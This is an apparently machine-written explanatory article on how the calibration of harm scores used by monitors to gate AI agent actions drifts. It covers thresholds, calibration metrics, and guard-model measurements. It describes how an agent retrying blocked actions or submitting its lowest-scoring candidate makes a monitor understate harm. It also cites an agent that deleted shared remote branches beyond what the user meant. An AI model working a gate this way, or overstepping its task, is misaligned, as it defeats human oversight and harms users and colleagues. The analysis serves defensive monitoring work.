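# Calibration drift in harm probability scores that gate agent actions

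## What a harm probability gate does and what calibration means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send requests over a network. Developers who do not want a person to approve every step can put a second model, the monitor, between the agent and its tools. The monitor gives each proposed action a harm score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the action is to cause harm. A gate then allows the action if the score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

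The gate depends on its scores being calibrated, which means that they match how often harm occurs. For example, about 2% of the actions with a score of 2% should turn out harmful. Calibration drift is a change over time in how often harm occurs at a given score. It can make a strict threshold lax even if no one changes the threshold.

### One action at the gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of agent incidents. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the remote branches, which sit on a server that colleagues share, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

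With a gate in place, the monitor reads the proposed deletion command and some of the conversation before the command can run, then returns a score, say 4%. The gate blocks the command because the score is above its threshold, say 1%. What happens next depends on the product. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a separate reviewer agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may work freely. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, after a denial the main agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

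*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixed rules, rather than scores, for whatever an organisation will never permit, such as sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval. Scores then determine whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that blocking a harmless action costs B, that running a harmful one costs L, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the true probability of harm is p, running the action has an expected cost of pL and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

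p > B / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general rule that works for any table of costs. Its example is a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The cost of a mistake also varies with the size of the payment. Similarly, deleting a branch that holds a month of unmerged work is far worse than deleting one that colleagues have already merged. A gate with a single threshold therefore has to assume a typical L.

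The gate can also defer to a human reviewer, which Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, treats as one more action with its own cost. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, running the action is better than review when p is below R/L, and blocking it is better than review when p is above 1 − R/B. With R = 0.1 and the costs above, the gate should run actions below about 0.1%, block those above 90% and send the rest to a person. A low review cost and a reliable reviewer therefore make the middle band much wider.

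All of this holds for the true probability. If the score understates risk threefold, a gate set at 1% runs actions with up to about a 3% chance of harm. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected loss from such errors. When miscalibration changes the decision, the expected loss per action is (B + L) times the distance between the true frequency and the correct threshold. For an action with a true risk of 2.9%, that is 100 × 1.9%, or 1.9, nearly twice the loss from a needless block. When the decision stays the same, miscalibration adds no loss. For example, the gate blocks an action with a true risk of 60% even if its score is only 20%.

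Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that moving the threshold can replace correcting the scores, provided the frequency of harm never falls as the score rises. In the threefold case, an operator could triple the scores or lower the threshold to about 0.33%. Either way, the operator must know how often harm occurs at a given score.

Often nobody has that knowledge, only a guess at how large the error might be. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) considers a doctor who should treat patients above a 5% risk, because a needed treatment does 19 times as much good as a needless one does harm. If the predicted risk could be off in either direction, the threshold that minimises the worst-case regret is below 5%, since an underestimate can do much more harm than an overestimate. For a gate, which blocks actions rather than treating patients, the analogous advice is to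 set the threshold lower than the cost formula suggests.

The formula also works backwards, as a check on whether a score can be a probability. OpenAI's code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, which introduced a reviewer of this kind into Codex, asks a model for a risk score from 0 to 100 and approves anything below 80. Read as a probability, that threshold would imply that blocking a harmless action is four times as bad as running a harmful one. The prompt never ties the number to a frequency, so 79 is better understood as a grade. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety checker for agents that do scientific research, adds fixed weights to get a score between 0 and 1: 0.4 if the request is harmful, 0.4 if the combination of steps is risky, and up to 0.2 for unsafe tool use. The score looks more like a probability, but it can take only nine values, and the checker blocks anything above 0.5. Grades like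 these may sort actions well, but the formula doesn't apply to them until someone has measured how often actions with each grade cause harm.

### Calibration and discrimination

A harm score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes, the probability of harm among actions with score s is s. Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful actions above harmless ones. A common measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Dividing calibrated scores by three makes them too low but does not change their ranking, so discrimination stays the same. Simeone points out that a predictor which ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. Such a predictor is useless to a gate because every action would get the same score, and the gate would have to run all of them or none.

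A monitor can gain accuracy while its calibration gets worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared a small, old image classifier with a much deeper one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Calibration also only requires scores to be right on average. Suppose 1,000 actions have a score of 0.5%, of which 900 are test runs with a 0.2% chance of harm and 100 are remote deletions with a 3.2% chance. The expected number of harmful actions is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the score is calibrated, yet a gate with a 1% threshold lets all 100 deletions run. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this error "grouping loss". Adjusting the scores or the threshold can't remove it, because the monitor gives both kinds of action the same score.

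A reliability diagram, the usual way to show calibration, groups actions into bins by score and plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis against its fraction of harmful actions on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores fall along the diagonal, and points above it mean that the monitor understates risk. The standard ten bins of equal width work poorly for a gate, because the lowest bin runs from 0 to 10% and so contains the 1% threshold and probably almost every action. Narrower bins at the low end help, but they need a lot of data. If the true frequency of harm is 1%, a bin of 100 actions will contain no harmful actions more than a third of the time.

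### Expected calibration error when harm is rare

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, take the gap between the average score and the observed frequency of harm, then average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the actions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |h_b − s_b|,

where n_b is the number of actions in bin b, h_b the fraction of them that are harmful, s_b their average score, and n the total.

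Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor always outputs zero. All actions land in one bin, where the predicted and actual harm rates differ by 0.001, so the ECE is 0.1%. That looks excellent, but the monitor catches no harmful actions. Always outputting 0.1% would reduce the ECE to zero. *JUCAL* (2026) and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) both warn about constant predictors like these.

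A useful monitor can even have a worse ECE than a useless one. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor gives a score of 20% to 100 actions, including 9 of the harmful ones, and 0.01% to the rest. Of the 100 high-scoring actions, 9% are harmful, which is 11 points below their score. Because these are 1% of all actions, they add 0.11% to the ECE. The rest add almost nothing. So the monitor that detects nine of the ten harmful actions has an ECE of 0.11%, slightly worse than the one that detects none.

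*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a related pattern in real medical data. The classifiers' calibration error was much larger on patients who had a condition than on those who did not, and the aggregate ECE hid the difference. If patients were grouped by true outcome, some gap is expected, because even a calibrated score gives many real cases a low probability. The gap still matters for a harm probability gate, because the gate is meant to catch the rare class.

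ECE has statistical defects too. Its value depends on the choice of bins, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that it falls as the sample grows even when the model's calibration stays the same. Computed without bins, ECE can change sharply when the scores barely move. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a predictor that assigns one half to two equally common kinds of case, one always positive and the other never. Its ECE is zero, but raising the positive kind's score slightly and lowering the other's slightly sends the ECE to nearly one half. For a gate, a more direct check is the observed frequency of harm among actions with scores close to the threshold.

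### Three harm rates

Calibration describes the scores. How much harm gets past the gate is a separate matter, and people measure it in at least three ways. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4 | 796 | 800 |
| Blocked | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| Proposed | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The accepted harm rate, the share of accepted actions that are harmful, is 4/800, or 0.5%. The joint harm rate, the share of all proposals that are both harmful and accepted, is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for phone agents, sets its threshold to control the joint harm rate. The false negative rate, the share of harmful actions that the gate accepts, is 4/20, or 20%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it blocks, is 184/980, or about 19%.

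The joint harm rate equals the accepted harm rate times the share of actions accepted (0.5% × 0.8). It also equals the base rate, which is the share of proposals that are harmful, times the false negative rate (2% × 0.2). A joint rate can therefore be low because the monitor misses few harmful actions, because the agent proposes few, or because the gate blocks nearly everything. If this gate had accepted only eight actions, four of them harmful, the joint harm rate would still be 0.4%, even though half of the accepted actions were harmful.

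Decision logs alone are not enough to calculate any of the three. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Those counts measure how often the gate interrupts work, but someone would still have to find out which of the 713 did damage. If the score is calibrated, the expected accepted harm rate equals the average score of the accepted actions, so no one has to investigate each action to estimate it.

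### Correcting the scores

Recalibration uses new labelled cases to fit a correction from raw scores to observed frequencies, without changing the monitor. Platt scaling passes the raw score through an S-shaped logistic curve with a fitted slope and intercept. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It assumes less about the shape of the error than Platt scaling does, but usually needs more data. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits, its raw outputs before they become probabilities, by a single number T. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains that deep networks tend to be overconfident, so the fitted T is usually above 1, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

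Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but it suits a rare-harm gate less well because it can't raise all small scores by the same factor. A temperature that lifts 1% to 3% also lifts 0.1% to about 0.5%. Platt scaling can roughly triple all small scores by shifting the intercept.

*NEXUS* (2026), a safety layer for tool-using agents, applied both Platt scaling and isotonic regression to a scorer of agents' plans. It set a threshold of 10% for asking the user and 30% for blocking. Its benchmark had 428 synthetic cases, and the stated splits leave about 60 for calibration, which is too few to establish a frequency near 1%. Thresholds of 70% and 75% also gave the same F1 (a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms) on the test cases, so the F1 is weak evidence that the probabilities are right.

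### What makes a calibrated score drift

Guo and colleagues state that these methods assume the calibration data and the later data come from the same distribution. There are many reasons to doubt this for an agent in daily use. A mismatch between the two distributions is called dataset shift, and it takes several forms with different remedies.

Under covariate shift, the mix of actions changes but the chance of harm from a given action in its context does not. A perfect monitor would stay calibrated, but one that is right only on average can become miscalibrated. In the earlier example, test runs and remote deletions shared a score of 0.5%. If deletions grow from a tenth of that group to half, the harm rate at that score rises to 1.7%, and the gate still allows the actions.

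Under label shift, the base rate of harm changes, but harmful actions look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. If the odds of harm double for every action, a score of 1% now corresponds to about a 2% chance of harm. Elkan proved that the old and new base rates are enough to correct the scores in this case.

Finally, the relation between inputs and harm can change, so that the same command in the same context becomes more or less dangerous. This can happen because circumstances change, as when a team starts releasing from a previously neglected branch, or because the definition of harm changes. Anthropic's auto mode lets users edit which servers count as trusted and which kinds of action to block, so one line of configuration can reclassify a data transfer from harmful to harmless.

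A software update can involve more than one of these categories. A new monitor changes the scores even if the agent's actions stay the same. In the Codex change described above, for example, the reviewer uses GPT-5.4 where the provider offers it and the main agent's model otherwise, with a threshold of 80 in both cases. A new agent can change both the mix of actions and the base rate, and may also write commands that the monitor interprets less accurately.

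The gate also affects what the agent does next. In the OpenAI snapshot, the agent responded to four of the seven denials by continuing along a safer path and to the other three by stopping to ask the user. The substitute actions happen only because the gate refused something, and *agent-risk* (2026) notes that a log recorded with every action allowed contains no behaviour after a refusal. Selecting actions by their score can also change what the score means. Blocking removes evidence too, because an action that never ran has no outcome to label.

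Monitoring the scores catches only some calibration drift. A new mix of actions or a new base rate often changes the distribution of scores, which an operator can track without labels. But a change in the relation between inputs and harm can leave that distribution unchanged, and the operator then needs fresh labelled outcomes to detect it.

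## How selecting actions by a score can change what the score means

The actions a gate allows are not a random sample of those the agent proposed. A monitor's scores can therefore be perfectly calibrated across all proposed actions and still understate the harm among those that run. Whether this happens depends mainly on whether anything besides the score affects which actions are allowed.

### The condition for calibration to survive

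Suppose a calibrated monitor gives an action the score s, and some process then determines whether the action runs. The score keeps its meaning if, among actions with the same score, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to run. By Bayes' rule,

P(harm | s, runs) = P(harm | s) × P(runs | s, harm) / P(runs | s).

If selection carries no further information about harm, the last two probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves P(harm | s) = s.

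Selection changes the harm rate at a given score when harmful and harmless actions with that score are not equally likely to run. By Bayes' rule, selection multiplies the odds of harm at score s by P(runs | s, harm) / P(runs | s, harmless). For example, suppose 1% of the actions scored 1% are harmful before selection. If the harmful ones are three times as likely to run as the harmless ones, about 3% of those that run will be harmful.

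*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) calls calibration among accepted cases "selective calibration" and shows that selection can also improve calibration. In its toy example, a predictor is perfectly calibrated when a certain feature is present and off by a fixed amount when it is absent, so accepting only the cases with the feature reduces the calibration error to zero. Similarly, a monitor might be calibrated for shell commands but not for database queries. If every database query went to a person, the remaining scores would be calibrated.

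### A plain threshold passes

A gate that uses only the score meets the condition automatically, because at any given score it runs either every action or none, whether or not they are harmful.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions with calibrated scores: 9,000 scored 1%, 900 scored 10% and 100 scored 50%. The expected numbers of harmful actions are 90, 90 and 50, so the overall harm rate is 230 in 10,000, or 2.3%. A gate with a threshold of 5% lets only the first group run, and the expected harm rate in that group is 90 in 9,000, or 1%. The gate lowers the harm rate by blocking the riskier actions, without changing what a score of 1% means.

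Random exceptions don't change what the score means either. If an operator runs a random tenth of the actions scored 10%, perhaps to learn their outcomes, about 10% of the actions run will be harmful.

Some gates use a quantile instead of a fixed cutoff, for example by accepting the 80% of actions with the lowest scores. This rule depends only on how the scores rank the actions. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared both kinds of rule on models given altered images. With a quantile cutoff, Platt scaling changed no decision in any of 88 combinations of model and source. With a fixed cutoff of 0.9 on the model's confidence, it changed which cases passed, and in one set of results the error rate among accepted cases fell from 7.9% to 5.4%. A quantile gate therefore doesn't depend on calibration, but it also doesn't guarantee any limit on harm. A gate set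 to accept 80% of actions will still accept 80% on a day when half of them are dangerous.

### Trying again until an action passes

Many agents can propose another action after the gate refuses one. Suppose 5% of tasks are dangerous, meaning that any action that completes them does harm. On each try, the monitor rates the proposed action "low" for 90% of safe tasks and 20% of dangerous ones, independently of earlier tries, and "high" otherwise. On first tries, the chance that the task is dangerous is 1.2% after a "low" rating (0.05 × 0.2 out of 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) and about 30% after a "high" rating. A monitor that reports those two probabilities is calibrated on first tries, and a gate with a 5% threshold allows the actions rated "low".

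Now let the agent try up to five times. Out of 100,000 tasks, 5,000 are dangerous, and the expected numbers that pass are:

| Passes on try | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 85,500 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 800 | 8,550 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 640 | 855 | 43% |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 86% |
| 5 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| All five | 3,362 | 94,999 | 3.4% |

A task that passes now has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, nearly three times the monitor's estimate. The monitor is as accurate on the fifth try as on the first, but most safe tasks pass immediately and leave the pool, so dangerous tasks make up a growing share of later tries. With unlimited tries, every task eventually passes, so the chance that a passed task is dangerous equals the base rate of 5%.

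The effect requires a mixture of tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that within a single task, the share of accepted answers that are correct does not depend on the number of tries. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when models resubmitted programs until they passed a set of tests, the rate of wrong programs that passed rose with the number of attempts, because the easy problems were soon solved and the hard ones remained.

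This effect also requires the monitor's verdicts to vary between tries. If the monitor always repeated its first verdict on a task, retrying would not help, and an action that passed would still have a 1.2% chance of harm. Real monitors are presumably somewhere in between, since rewording a command may change the verdict while a deeper misunderstanding persists.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one action several times from trying several actions. If the monitor judged the first action five times, independently, and the gate required a majority of "low" verdicts, the danger among passing tasks would drop from 1.2% to 0.3%. Giving the agent five tries instead raises it to 3.4%. But the benefit of rechecking depends on the judgments being independent, and judges often make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong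 answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge with a majority vote of nine calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted on those problems from 50.7% to 53.4%, but cut it by a quarter on a set of science questions.

Given the table, a simple repair would be for the monitor to treat earlier refusals as evidence. It would then report 8.6% for a "low" verdict on the second try, and the 5% gate would block the action.

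### Choosing the lowest of many scores

An agent can also prepare several candidate actions and submit the one with the lowest score. Suppose it has ten candidates, each with a true risk of 5%. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the monitor's score for each action equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The log-odds of 5% are −2.94. The lowest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the centre, at −4.48, which corresponds to a score of about 1.1%. So the agent typically submits an action with a score of about 1.1% and an actual risk of 5%. If the agent had only one such action to submit, a gate with a 1% threshold would pass it about 5% of the time. When the agent can choose from ten, the lowest score falls below 1% about 40% of the time.

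The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They described someone who estimates the value of several alternatives, picks the one with the highest estimate and is, on average, disappointed. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures. If the alternatives are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise in the estimates with three alternatives and 1.54 with ten.

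Ben-Haim also gives a short proof, which works for risks once the signs are reversed. If C is the candidate with the lowest score and B is the one with the lowest true risk, then C's score is no higher than B's, and C's true risk is no lower than B's. The score minus the true risk is therefore no larger for C than for B. If the scores are unbiased, that difference averages zero for B, so it averages zero or less for C, which means that C's score on average either matches its true risk or understates it.

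Real differences between candidates weaken the optimizer's curse, because the selected candidate is then more often the best one, but the curse weakens more slowly than the original paper indicated. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the expected disappointment for three alternatives spaced one standard deviation apart. It is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, even though the best alternative is selected 73% of the time.

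Selection also changes the score's meaning less when the scores share an error. If a monitor misclassifies a live database as a test copy, the scores for all ten candidate actions fall together. Picking the lowest doesn't add to that error, but the original error remains.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that a choice can be good even when its estimated value is too optimistic. Here the agent loses nothing by taking the action with the lowest score, since all ten candidates are equally risky. But a gate compares the score with a fixed threshold, so the score itself must be accurate as well as the ranking.

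### Why a correct Bayesian estimate is immune

The ten-candidate example is consistent with the result about thresholds because its scores were never calibrated. They were unbiased, which means that the scores of actions with the same true risk average out to that risk (in log-odds). Calibration requires that actions with the same score turn out harmful as often as the score predicts. In the example, actions scored 1.1% are harmful 5% of the time even if nobody chooses between them. A reliability diagram with enough data would have revealed this problem before any selection.

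A Bayesian estimate turns an unbiased score into a calibrated one by combining it with a prior, the distribution of true risks before seeing the scores. Suppose the true log-odds are spread around −2.94 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise. The best estimate of the log-odds is then halfway between the raw score's log-odds and −2.94. A raw score of 1.1% becomes 2.4%, and averaging over the remaining uncertainty gives a probability of harm of about 3%. If the true risks don't vary at all, as in the ten-candidate example, the estimate is 5% whatever the raw score.

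Choosing the action with the lowest corrected estimate does not cause further underestimation of harm on average. The estimate already accounts for all the evidence that determines the choice, so knowing that an action was chosen adds no information about its harm. This is the condition stated at the start of this section.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that compare versions of a product. (The winner's curse is essentially the same bias.) A correct Bayesian estimate of the effects needs no adjustment for selection when a company tests many different changes and launches the ones with good results, but it does need one when the company tests a single change repeatedly and looks only at the successful tests. Retries at a gate resemble the second case,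 because the task's danger stays fixed while the agent collects new verdicts on it.

The prior has to match the actions the agent proposes, and the noise model has to match the monitor's actual errors. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. For a gate, the obvious source is past actions with known outcomes, but a prior fitted to last month's actions becomes inaccurate when the base rate changes.

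The estimate must also use everything that influenced the choice. If all ten candidates are ways of doing the same task, the other nine scores are evidence about the chosen action. Nine high scores and one low one suggest that the task is dangerous and the low score is a mistake. A monitor that scores each candidate separately doesn't use this evidence, even if it is calibrated on single actions.

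Errors in the most extreme scores matter more as the number of candidates grows. Iyengar proves that, with more candidates, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring answer approaches the accuracy of answers in the highest group of scores. For an agent that picks the action with the lowest harm score, the harm rate likewise approaches the rate among the very lowest-scoring actions, where an operator has seen the fewest harmful cases. The reliability of extreme scores can vary widely between tasks. In Iyengar's comparison, submitting the answer with the highest combined score was right 86–93% of the time on the mathematics problems, against about 81% for selection by judges. On the science questions it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than selection with a single judge call.

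### When the agent chooses for usefulness

An agent normally chooses actions because they help with its task, and it may never see their harm scores. Its choices can still distort the scores' calibration if usefulness and harm are related among actions with the same score, as they often will be. For example, overwriting a shared file is quicker than merging two versions by hand, and a broad access key works where a narrow one fails.

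Suppose that, of the possible actions scored 1%, one in ten is a shortcut with a 5.5% risk and the others have a 0.5% risk. Their average risk is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%, so the score is calibrated over all of them. The agent considers five such actions for each task and takes a shortcut if there is one among them, which happens 41% of the time. The harm rate among its chosen actions is therefore 0.41 × 5.5% + 0.59 × 0.5%, or about 2.5%, even though each has a score of 1%.

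Unlike the optimizer's curse, this effect does not depend on noise. Even if the monitor had the right prior and a perfect account of its own errors, its score would be too low for the actions it receives, because the agent's preference depends on something the score leaves out. Actions with different risks share the same score, which is the grouping loss described in the previous section, and the agent's choice among them turns that loss into miscalibration. In the worst case, the most rewarding action is the harmful one. The error can also go the other way: if careful actions tend to be the useful ones, the scores will be too high.

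Mudd and colleagues simulated a similar problem, which they call hidden selection. They selected experiments using two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but estimated the effect on only one. A standard Bayesian correction worked well when the measures were unrelated, but it performed worse as the correlation between them rose.

A better monitor could check for the feature that makes an action attractive to the agent, which in this example is being a shortcut. That would separate actions with a 5.5% chance of harm from those with a 0.5% chance, and a 1% gate would block the riskier group. But the operator has to know which feature to check for. Otherwise, the operator has to measure harm among the actions the agent actually chooses.

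### Corrections and their limits

Pulling noisy estimates towards a common centre, as in the Bayesian example, is called shrinkage. Mudd and colleagues tested it on 167 experiments at Meta that the company later repeated with new participants. Compared with taking the first result at face value, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by about 12%, and a hybrid method that shrinks extreme results less reduced it by about 21%.

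The hybrid is relevant to harm scores because ordinary shrinkage assumes that extreme cases are mostly noise. In simulations where a few true effects were very large, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction. Harm is probably distributed this way, with many nearly harmless actions and a few terrible ones. If the typical risk is 1% and a monitor correctly gives an action 40%, shrinking that estimate halfway toward 1% in log-odds lowers it to about 8%. A gate that blocks actions above 1% would still block it, but a reviewer who sorts blocked actions by risk might reach it too late.

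Corrections for selection can overshoot. *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* (2023) examines Bayesian methods that model the selection but start from a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible. When selection favours large estimates, these methods tend to underestimate the true effect. A gate selects actions with low harm scores, so a similar overcorrection would overstate the risk of those actions and block too many harmless ones.

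Fresh evaluation avoids the need for a prior. The agent picks a candidate using one set of scores, then estimates its risk with a new score whose errors are independent of the first set's. In the ten-candidate example, the new score would centre on 5%, because the errors that helped the candidate win don't affect it. Independent errors are hard to get, as the eight judges' shared mistakes show. If the agent can try another candidate whenever the new score is too high, that score becomes part of the selection and loses its advantage.

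In experiments, the equivalent is to choose the winner on one half of the data and estimate its effect on the other. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared this with several alternatives in simulations and found that no method was best in every case. Cross-fitting, which swaps the two halves and averages the results, had the least bias when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when one option was much better. A third approach calculates the distribution of an option's estimate given that the option won. Its margin of error can become infinite when the leading options are nearly tied, which is likely when an agent proposes ten variants of the same command.

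Analytic corrections do not require held-out data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a formula for the optimistic bias in a chosen decision's estimated performance and subtracts that bias. The formula requires knowing the cost function and the rule that produced the decision. That rule is unavailable when a language model weighs candidate actions in ways its developers cannot write down.

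Choosing a threshold is also a form of selection. An operator who tries twenty thresholds on the same labelled actions and keeps the one with the best results will tend to underestimate the harm that threshold lets through. In *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, Zhou and Zhu (2026) study a similar case, where a person picks a risk level after seeing the estimated trade-offs. They set aside part of the data beforehand and recalculate the risk on it after the choice, which makes the risk guarantee valid again.

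The most direct correction is to calibrate on selected actions. The operator labels a sample of the actions that passed, under the agent's actual retries and preferences, and fits the scores to those outcomes. The operator does not need to know why the scores were off. This would replace 1.2% with 3.4% in the retry example, and 1% with 2.5% in the shortcut example.

*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) warns that a system can improve its calibration by rejecting good cases. If a predictor gives 70% confidence both to answers that are right 70% of the time and to answers that are right 99% of the time, rejecting the better group leaves the remaining scores perfectly calibrated. A gate tuned only for calibration could therefore block actions that are safer than their scores suggest and run the others. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is more sensible, because their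 scores are more likely to be wrong. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a selector that takes unfamiliarity into account.

A correction fitted to selected actions also depends on how those actions were selected. If the operator in the retry example raised the limit from five tries to ten, the danger among passing tasks would rise from 3.4% to 4.5%, and the fitted figure would be out of date even though the monitor and the tasks had not changed. The labelled sample contains no blocked actions, so it is of little use for predicting what would happen at a looser threshold.

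Replacing the agent can have the same effect. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller model under 19 automatic scorers with fixed thresholds. The larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of them. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9, which is what chance would produce. An operator who switches to a more capable agent therefore needs new labelled actions from that agent before relying on the old threshold.

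## Guard models for chat and how well their scores match harm rates

Chat services use guard models to check users' prompts and the assistant's responses, and block what the guard classifies as unsafe. Guard models mostly judge text rather than actions, but their scores, like those of an agent's monitor, may not match actual harm rates. Researchers have measured the calibration of many guard models.

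### Reading a probability from a guard model

A guard model gives its verdict as a word. To choose that word, it computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. The usual way to get a harm score is to take the logits of the tokens "unsafe" and "safe", ignore all the others, and rescale the two so that their probabilities add up to 1:

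harm score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)).

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If they are equal, the score is 50%. If the "safe" logit is higher by 4.6, the score is 1%, and if it is higher by 6.9, the score is 0.1%. Some guards answer "yes" or "no" instead, and the calculation is the same. This calculation doesn't work for closed services that return only a verdict.

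A guard model's harm score comes from its probability for the next word, which need not match any frequency of harm. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave several guards a prompt containing only a space. WildGuard put 99.5% on "safe", for a harm score of 0.5%, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive put only 29.4% on "safe", for a harm score of about 71%.

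### Nine guards on twelve datasets

That test was part of the first broad measurement of guard models' calibration, which covered nine open models and 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Six of the nine guards were overconfident. WildGuard and two versions of Meta's Llama-Guard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

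Calibration varied widely across the datasets behind these averages. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another, so an operator who had tested it only on the first would have greatly underestimated its calibration error on the second.

These figures describe the guard's confidence in its verdict, not the harm score itself. A harm score of 5% counts as 95% confidence in "safe", so it goes into the same bin as a harm score of 95%, and their errors can cancel. Suppose a guard gives 500 messages a harm score of 5%, and 10% of them are harmful. It gives another 500 a score of 95%, and all of them are harmful. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time in the first group and 100% in the second, or 95% overall, matching its confidence, so the ECE is zero. Yet the low-scoring messages, which a gate would let through, are harmful twice as often as their score indicates.

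The error rates that Liu and colleagues list for the Llama-Guard models are more direct evidence about the low scores. Llama-Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.4% of the 971 safe prompts in the WildGuardMix test set and missed 34.9% of the 754 unsafe ones. It therefore classified about 1,190 prompts as safe, and about 263 of them (22%) were harmful. Most of its verdicts on this set had a confidence above 90%, so many of those prompts probably had harm scores below 10%.

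That 22% depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set, which is 44%. If 1% of a service's prompts were harmful and the guard's error rates stayed the same, about 0.4% of the prompts it classified as safe would be harmful. Its scores could then overstate harm in use, even if they understate it on the benchmark.

Attacks made calibration worse. On prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard's F1 was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. A guard can have a high F1 despite poor calibration because F1 depends only on which side of 50% each score falls. The other five guards tested on these prompts had ECEs between 40% and 69%.

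### When a different model writes the responses

Liu and colleagues also grouped responses to such attacks by the chatbot that wrote them. The guard and the kind of request stayed the same across groups, but the chatbot changed. An operator makes a similar change when replacing an agent but keeping its monitor.

| Guard | Lowest ECE (chatbot) | Highest ECE (chatbot) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0% (Qwen) | 30.1% (Solar) |
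| Llama-Guard 2 | 5.8% (Qwen) | 39.4% (Zephyr) |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |
| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |

Some of this variation is noise, because each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses and the ECE calculation used 15 bins. A perfectly calibrated guard with confidences spread evenly between 50% and 100% would have an ECE of about 11% on 60 responses by chance alone. That figure would be smaller for a guard with mostly high confidences, as several of these guards had. The smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an ECE of 37%.

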